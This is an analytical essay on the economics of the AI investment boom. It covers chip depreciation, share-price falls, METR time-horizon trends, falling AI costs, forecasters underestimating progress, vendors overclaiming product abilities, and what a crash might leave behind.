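Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that costs $10 billion a year to run, and its investors require a return of 8%.

| Useful life of the equipment | Revenue needed each year |
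|---|---|
| 2 years | $68 billion |
| 3 years | $51 billion |
| 6 years | $35 billion |
| 10 years | $28 billion |

The figures are invented, but they show how much the revenue a company needs depends on how long its chips last. If it expects six years of use and gets three, it needs nearly 50% more revenue than it planned.

The spending is already straining some very profitable companies. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to recover by 2028, according to Ifeng. Unlike the online retailers of the 1990s, these companies have other large businesses to fall back on.

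The revenue forecasts for AI have also been too low, unlike those of the railway promoters, which were too high. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd admits that his own forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

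### Evidence for and against a bubble

Wang and Chen reviewed the evidence for and against an AI bubble in May 2026. Their evidence against a bubble includes Nvidia's large sales of AI chips, experiments in which AI made workers more productive, and real shortages of chips and electricity that help explain high profits. Their evidence for one includes spending that has outrun sales in parts of the industry, private funding concentrated in a few firms, and customers who struggle to turn pilots into profit.

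Much of this evidence fits both views. Nvidia's sales show real demand, for example, but customers sometimes order twice during a shortage and cancel later. Investors' money can also circulate within the industry, so that one firm's AI spending depends on revenue from another heavy spender on AI.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They see the most risk among highly valued private developers of models, speculative data-centre projects, and firms with thin profits that sell applications built on other companies' models. Their paper is a structured judgement and contains no new estimates. If they are right about the application firms, the risk matters to buyers, because these firms sell many of the products that offices use.

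### What falling share prices show

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and Xinhua described another fall on 4 December.

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect in future. In a common simplified formula,

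price = next year's profit / (return investors require − expected growth)

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 per share next year and its profits to grow by 5% a year, and they require a return of 9%. The share is worth 10 / (0.09 − 0.05) = $250. If they now expect growth of 4%, it is worth 10 / (0.09 − 0.04) = $200. The price has fallen by a fifth, although the company's products work as they did before.

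Reuters reported that investors in November worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Only the worry about returns has much to do with how useful the products are, and even a useful product may earn little if rivals sell a similar one cheaply. Twelve days after the November drop, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua.

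Nvidia's revenue mostly reflects how much companies are spending on data centres, not whether AI products help their users. If products were failing, customers would cancel subscriptions and trials would disappoint. Share prices might fall as a result, but price movements alone don't show whether the products work, and that includes the rise in AI shares before October.

### Rate of improvement

The generative-AI wave differs from earlier booms mainly in how fast its products improve. A factory owner who bought an electric motor in 1900 could expect the next year's model to be much the same. An AI product may become far more capable, or far cheaper to run, within a year.

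METR, whose trials found that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
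4. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%.

METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, they grow eightfold in a year. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

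The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

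A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day of somebody's job. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and answers that software can check, and it compares models with people who are new to the project. Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

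Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. The paper compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam estimated many of these horizons from a general index of test scores. Impossible tasks may also distort the comparison, because no model can reach 80% if more than a fifth of a company's tasks cannot be done by anyone. Even so, a seller who quotes a test horizon as the length of job a customer can hand over may be exaggerating many times over.

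Costs have fallen even faster than horizons have grown. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye calculate that this is 54 times as fast as electricity prices fell up to 1973, which implies that electricity became roughly 5% cheaper each year.

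That comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because people buy electricity by the unit but nobody buys benchmark scores. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr points out that some of the fall in prices may come from AI companies selling at a loss. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later.

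When the price of an AI draft falls 13-fold, a buyer's total cost may fall much less. Suppose that at the shop with 50 support agents, each email takes six minutes of an agent's time, which costs $2, and each AI draft costs 13 cents. If the price of a draft falls to one cent, the cost per email falls from $2.13 to $2.01, or about 6%.

### Claims that come true after launch

If a software firm had announced in August 2025 that its AI agent could complete five-hour programming tasks at least half the time, the claim would have been premature, but METR's measurements of the leading models show that it would soon have come true.

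| METR added the result | Model | Time horizon | The firm's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2.3 hours | False |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Borderline |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | True |

The last estimate is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, but even the low end exceeds five hours. The firm could therefore have made its claim true in about six months by switching to a better model.

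If the trend holds, the wait for any exaggerated horizon is

months until true = doubling time × log₂(claimed horizon / actual horizon)

When horizons double every four months, a twofold exaggeration comes true in four months and a tenfold one in about 13. Cotra reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that slower pace, a tenfold exaggeration would have taken at least 20 months to come true.

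The faster models improve, the less likely buyers are to catch an exaggeration while it is still false, and this rewards sellers who make claims early. The firm that claimed in August 2025 that its product could handle five-hour tasks could sign customers before its careful rivals did, and a customer who spent six months testing the product might find that the fault was already gone.

The firm still overclaimed, because its evidence in August supported only about 2.3 hours. It could have honestly presented five hours as a forecast and pointed to the trend.

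Better models also cannot make every claim true. Whether the shop saves the promised 30% of its staff costs depends on the model, how long agents spend checking its output, and what managers do with the time saved.

### Forecasts that were too low

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. This record is the best evidence against the view that AI is simply overhyped.

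| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
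| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well. Critics who dismissed these leaders' predictions about capability as sales talk were therefore often less accurate than the leaders.

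The record is less one-sided in some places. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined another survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. That group's largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where its forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Most of the forecasts Todd scored concern tests with checkable answers, on which AI has improved fastest. Forecasters did not expect large effects on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none.

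Forecasters can underestimate how capable the best models will become even while vendors overstate what a particular product does for its buyer today, because these are separate claims. Suppose a software firm tells the shop in January that its tool will handle refunds unaided within six months, and the feature arrives after 18 months. By Todd's rule, that is a fairly good forecast. But if the shop signed a one-year contract to get the feature, it paid for the whole year without receiving it.

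Real progress can make overclaiming easier. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, observes that people now use "AI" for ordinary machine learning, for the most advanced systems and for systems that do not exist yet. So news that a model has solved a famous problem can lend credibility to an unrelated email tool. Karpf concludes that the promised AI future is vaporware, though AI itself is not. That is too broad as a general rule, because solving famous mathematical problems was part of that future until recently.

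### Delay before measurable benefit

Researchers measured time savings on writing tasks within four months of ChatGPT's release, whereas electric motors took decades to show a benefit in national figures. Company-wide gains from generative AI have been slower, and most executives surveyed around the start of 2026 reported no effect on sales per employee. One explanation is the productivity J-curve, in which the gains from a new technology appear only after companies have reorganised their work. Wang and Chen warn that share prices may already include the profits that companies will earn only after that reorganisation.

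Rapid improvement could shorten this delay, because a more capable tool may fit into existing work with fewer changes. But it could also lengthen the delay. If the shop spends a year retraining its agents to check drafts, and by then the tool can resolve most requests alone, the shop may have to reorganise again before it has recovered the cost of the first attempt. A manager who expects this may sensibly wait, which delays the benefit further.

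### What a crash would leave

Investors in railways and fibre-optic cable lost heavily, but the public kept the networks. Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that an AI crash could leave much less behind.

Kshirsagar argues that AI chips have a much shorter useful life than the equipment built in earlier booms. Railway track laid in the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s, power stations ran for 40 or 50 years, and much of the fibre from the 1990s is still in use. Kshirsagar gives AI chips one to three years, because they wear out under heavy use and newer ones soon outclass them. If so, a new company could not buy a failed data centre cheaply and use its old chips to compete with rivals that have the latest ones.

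Kshirsagar also argues that the big cloud companies are better placed than railways were to capture their customers' gains. Railways charged farmers by weight and distance, and regulators eventually limited their rates. Railways could not easily tell which farms were most profitable and were badly placed to run farms themselves, so farmers kept much of what they gained from reaching larger markets. The big cloud companies face no such limit on their prices, can tell from usage which of their customers' products are succeeding, and already sell competing software. Kshirsagar adds that capturing these gains could prevent a crash by making the spending profitable, but the benefits would then go mainly to the owners of the infrastructure.

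Customers pay much less each year for the same AI performance, which is evidence against the claim that owners can keep most of the gains. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance only briefly before competition drives the price down. EconoFact describes a possible outcome where the AI industry shrinks while the businesses that use AI continue to profit from it. However, low prices may not last if companies are selling at a loss, or if a crash leaves only the few richest suppliers.

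Old chips may also be worth more than Kshirsagar allows. According to Roodman and Bye's figures, the cost of achieving a given test score has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing power, so cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall. If better software explains much of the rest, a three-year-old chip can do more useful work today than when it was new. Such chips might be enough for a university or a hospital, though probably not for a company trying to catch up with the leading developers.

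Data centres also include buildings and power supplies that outlast the chips. Wang and Chen compare them to the fibre networks that telecoms companies overbuilt in the early 2000s, which eventually proved useful, although their timing and financing were often wrong. The financing could be a problem again. Nearly half of Meta's more than $800 billion in commitments is for leases that have not yet begun, and some of these last 30 years, long enough for ten generations of chips if each works for three years.

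Kshirsagar's main counter-argument to his own position is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The files do not wear out, and others would keep their copies if the developer went bankrupt. He wants governments to support these models, for example by giving the public access to computing power. Knowledge would also survive, since a mathematical proof found with AI remains valid whatever happens to the company that found it.

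The effect on individual customers would depend largely on how they had bought their AI. If the shop ran its drafting tool on a downloaded model and had its own copy of the software, it could keep using the tool after the supplier closed. If the shop rented access, the tool could stop working within days, as the Ai Pin did.
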